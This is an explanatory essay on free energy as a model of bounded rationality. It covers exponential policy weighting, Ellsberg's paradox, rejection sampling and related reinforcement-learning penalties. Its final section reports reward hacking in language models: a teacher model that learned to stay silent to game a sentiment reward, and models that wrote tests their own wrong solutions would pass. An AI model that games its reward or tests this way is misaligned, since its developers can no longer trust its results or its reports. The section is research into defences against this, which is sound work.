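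In general, as α grows, all the probability moves to the best policies that P₀ does not exclude, and the agent becomes an exact maximiser. As α approaches zero, searching stops being worthwhile and the agent draws its policy from the starting distribution, P₀.

Wingate and colleagues' search used the same weights with α fixed at 1, so its distribution depended on the scale of the rewards. Here, α has units and changes with that scale. If the rewards are 10 times larger, the same search effort converts into 10 times as much utility, so α is 10 times smaller and the distribution doesn't change.

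Randomising can raise free energy, although it never raises SEU. In the coin game, an agent that knows both expected utilities should guess heads. Choosing randomly makes sense only for an agent that hasn't compared the options and would have to search further to do so.

### Negative α and Ellsberg's boxes

When α is negative, the same formula gives more weight to worse outcomes. This can describe how an agent values events outside its control, though it would be a strange way for the agent to choose its own policy. The agent behaves as if an opponent could shift the probabilities against it, but were penalised for moving them away from the agent's model. The penalty for a given shift grows as α approaches zero. At α = 0, the agent trusts its model fully and uses the ordinary average. As α goes to minus infinity, it considers only the worst outcome possible under its model.

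Ortega and colleagues use this to explain why many people prefer Ellsberg's box with 50 red and 50 black balls to the box with an unknown mixture. Their agent starts with a uniform prior over the 101 possible mixtures but doesn't trust it. If winning is worth 1, the value of a bet on red from the unknown box is

(1/α) · ln[average of e^(αr) over all mixtures], where r is the share of red balls

This bet is worth 0.50 at α = 0, about 0.46 at α = −1 and about 0.32 at α = −5. A bet on black has the same value by symmetry, and a bet on the known box is worth 0.50 for either colour. An agent with any negative α therefore prefers the known box, whichever colour wins.

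It can do this because its probabilities change with the bet. At α = −5, the agent expects about 19% red balls when betting on red and about 81% when betting on black. The same formula describes people who trust whoever filled the box to be generous. At α = 5, either bet on the unknown box is worth about 0.68.

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent have used a KL penalty of this kind in economics to model decision-makers who doubt their models. Unlike the maxmin rule, this approach needs only one prior and one number, which sets how much the agent distrusts its model. But neither Ellsberg's problem nor the theory determines that number. Because the theory can represent almost any degree of distrust, its ability to fit people's choices is only weak evidence for it.

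### Drawing policies until one is good enough

An agent doesn't have to calculate Z to choose a policy with the right probability. Ortega and colleagues give a simple procedure, a form of rejection sampling:

1. Draw a candidate π from the starting distribution P₀.
2. Evaluate its utility, U(π).
3. Accept it with probability e^(α(U(π) − U*)), where U* is the highest attainable utility.
4. If the candidate is rejected, draw another.

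A policy with utility U* always passes. At α = 10, a policy with utility 0.1 below U* passes with probability 0.37, and one 0.5 below passes with probability 0.007. Multiplying each policy's starting probability by its acceptance probability gives weights proportional to P₀(π) · e^(αU(π)), as the theory requires.

The procedure resembles satisficing, a term Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s for searching until an option is good enough. Simon's agent has a fixed standard, while an agent using this procedure sometimes accepts a poor candidate and often rejects a fairly good one.

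To illustrate the procedure, Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million policies. They spaced a million values of x evenly between 0 and 1, gave each policy the utility x², and shuffled the policies so that their order gave no information about their utility. The starting distribution was uniform, so a policy drawn from it has an average utility of 1/3. Finding the best policy for certain takes a million evaluations.

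At α = 10, the probability that a draw succeeds is the average of e^(−10(1 − x²)), which is about 0.053. The agent therefore needs about 19 draws on average, and the policy it accepts has a mean utility of about 0.89. With a billion policies instead of a million, both figures would barely change if the utilities had the same distribution.

Most of that saving comes from settling for a good policy rather than from the exponential rule. An agent could instead draw a fixed number of policies, n, and keep the best, which has a mean utility of n/(n + 2) in this example.

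| α | Average draws | Mean utility of accepted policy | Mean utility of the best of the same number, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 19 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 199 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Keeping the best of 19 draws is slightly better on average than rejection sampling and much more reliable. It gives a policy worth less than 0.5 about 0.1% of the time, compared with 1% for rejection sampling. It always takes 19 draws, while rejection sampling takes more than 50 about 7% of the time. It also doesn't require α or U*.

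This does not contradict the proof that exponential weighting is optimal, because the proof assumes a penalty on KL divergence, not on the number of policies evaluated. At α = 10, exponential weighting has a slightly better free energy (0.706) than keeping the best of 19 (0.705). But if each evaluation is penalised, an agent should prefer keeping the best of 19 here.

### What the theory adds and what it needs

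Rejection sampling does have some practical advantages. The agent can judge each candidate separately and use any policy that passes. Many processors can therefore work at once without comparing their results. The random order also protects the agent from an opponent who arranges the candidates so that a fixed search finds the bad ones first. Keeping the best of a random sample offers the same protection, and processors can share that work too, though the agent has to compare their results at the end.

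The theory's main contribution is a single formula for how utility, prior knowledge and limited search affect a choice. The formula gives a precise meaning to being partly rational, with exact maximisation as one extreme. It also implies that the difficulty of a decision depends on how much probability P₀ assigns to good policies, rather than on how many policies there are. If each policy is split into a hundred variants with the same utility, and the policy's starting probability is divided among them, the search takes no longer.

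The procedure requires U*, the utility of the best policy, which the agent usually can't know without solving the original problem. An upper limit on utility is a safe substitute, but it can make the search much longer. If the agent sets U* to 1 when the best policy is worth only 0.5, it needs about 148 times as many draws at α = 10. If it sets U* too low, the search accepts every policy above that level with certainty and no longer favours the best among them.

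The agent also needs a starting distribution under which good policies are reasonably common. If one policy in a million is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, then with a uniform start, the good policy's final probability reaches one half only when α is about 13.8. Reaching that probability takes about 500,000 draws on average. The exponential rule doesn't make a rare policy easier to find, so the agent needs either prior knowledge or luck in an unstructured search.

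Finally, the agent has to evaluate each candidate quickly and accurately. Ortega and colleagues assume that each evaluation takes a constant number of steps, but in a partially observable environment the agent may have to rely on estimates from simulated runs. Errors in these estimates distort the weights, because an overestimate raises an exponential weight by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, they raise a policy's average weight by about 13% at α = 10 and by a factor of about 7 at α = 40. Greater rationality in the theory's sense therefore requires more accurate estimates as well as more draws.

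Somebody also has to choose α. An agent that tried to find the best value would be metareasoning again, which leads to the same regress. In practice it can use a rough value or stop when time runs out, which is also how the chess program avoids the problem. The free energy usefully describes such an agent, but it doesn't prove that its stopping rule is good.

### Decisions over many steps

The same approach extends to decision trees by giving each branching point its own α. Where the Bellman equation takes a maximum or an average over the next branches, the agent uses (1/α) · ln of the weighted average of e^(αV), where V is a branch's immediate reward plus the value of what follows. A large positive α at the agent's own choices and an α near zero for the environment give approximately the usual SEU calculation. A large negative α for the environment gives planning against an opponent, and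 a positive one gives an agent that expects good luck. Calculating all these values still requires working through the whole tree, so Ortega and colleagues give a sampling procedure that draws paths through it. But moving between points with different values of α can require several successes from the same branch. If the agent's α is 10 and the environment's is 0.1, the procedure needs 100 successes in a row. It therefore takes more computation as the environment's α gets closer to zero, where the calculation becomes an ordinary average over the environment's responses.

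### Related methods in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses similar penalties for other purposes. In each round of relative entropy policy search, which Jan Peters, Katharina Mülling and Yasemin Altün introduced in 2010, an agent improves its policy while limiting the KL divergence between the distribution of states and actions in its latest data and the distribution that the new policy would produce. This again leads to an exponential weighting, with the limit determining α. The limit is meant to stop a few lucky results from drastically changing the agent's behaviour.

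Each round starts from the distribution the previous round produced, so the penalty limits the change in each round but not the total change. In a simple choice with exactly known utilities, ten rounds at α = 1 multiply the original probabilities by e^(10U), the same as one round at α = 10. With enough rounds, the agent approaches exact maximisation. In Ortega and colleagues' theory, free energy measures the total distance from one fixed starting distribution, so it continues to limit how far the agent moves.

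Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning gives the agent a bonus at every step for choosing actions unpredictably. The bonus is proportional to the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. For a fixed set of actions, the bonus is equivalent, up to a constant, to a KL penalty for departing from a uniform distribution. Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues published a widely used algorithm of this kind, soft actor-critic, in 2018. It uses the bonus to keep the agent exploring and to make training more stable.

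A uniform starting distribution makes the result depend on how the programmer lists the actions. Suppose turning left and turning right are equally good. With two actions, the agent turns left half the time. If the programmer replaces "turn right" with nine equally good ways of turning right, the agent turns left a tenth of the time. Free energy avoids this if the starting probability of "turn right" is divided among the nine variants.

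An entropy bonus also doesn't depend on how much the agent would learn from an action. The bonus for randomising between two actions is the same whether the agent already knows their results or has never tried them.

In a related method, KL-control, the penalty can make planning easier. Emanuel Todorov showed in 2006 that if an agent can choose the probabilities of the next state directly, and is penalised for changing them from what they would be without its intervention, the Bellman equation no longer requires a search for the best action. The exponentials of the state values then satisfy a set of linear equations, which computers solve efficiently. The penalty represents the effort of control, such as pushing a robot's arm off its natural path, rather than limited thinking.

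### The same penalty in language models

Developers often train language models to maximise a reward minus a KL penalty for departing from an earlier version of the model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes the penalty as a widely used defence against reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in the reward instead of doing what its developers want. This objective has the same mathematical form as free energy, but here the starting distribution, which is the earlier model, serves as a standard of acceptable behaviour.

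*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how this defence can fail when the earlier model is a prediction of trusted people's behaviour. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor assigns some probability to actions those people would never take, especially if the actions are simple to describe. Training can then make those actions common with only a small KL penalty. For an idealised Bayesian predictor, the paper proves that after a simple, unprecedented event, some policy has nearly the highest possible reward and a small total divergence from the predictor, whatever the trusted people would have done.

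They also trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarding it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies and strictly limiting the KL divergence over the whole conversation. With a limit of 20 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and an empty student reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, and continuing the pattern added little. Another language model rated the original teacher better in 89% of comparisons. The experiment supports the idea that training can amplify simple, unlikely behaviour, but Cohen and colleagues say that current models were too weak to show the full failure in their theorem.

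One proposal is to use a more pessimistic predictor, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it and asks for help when too little probability remains. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this predictor.

Later experiments have found other drawbacks of the usual KL penalty. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models trained on programming tasks without a safeguard learned to write tests that their own wrong solutions would pass. Under one prompt, they did this in up to half of their responses. A stronger penalty suppressed the cheating, but mainly by preventing useful change, so accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from steering training towards policies where small changes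 in the model's parameters have little effect on the reward, since the reward tends to be more accurate for such policies.
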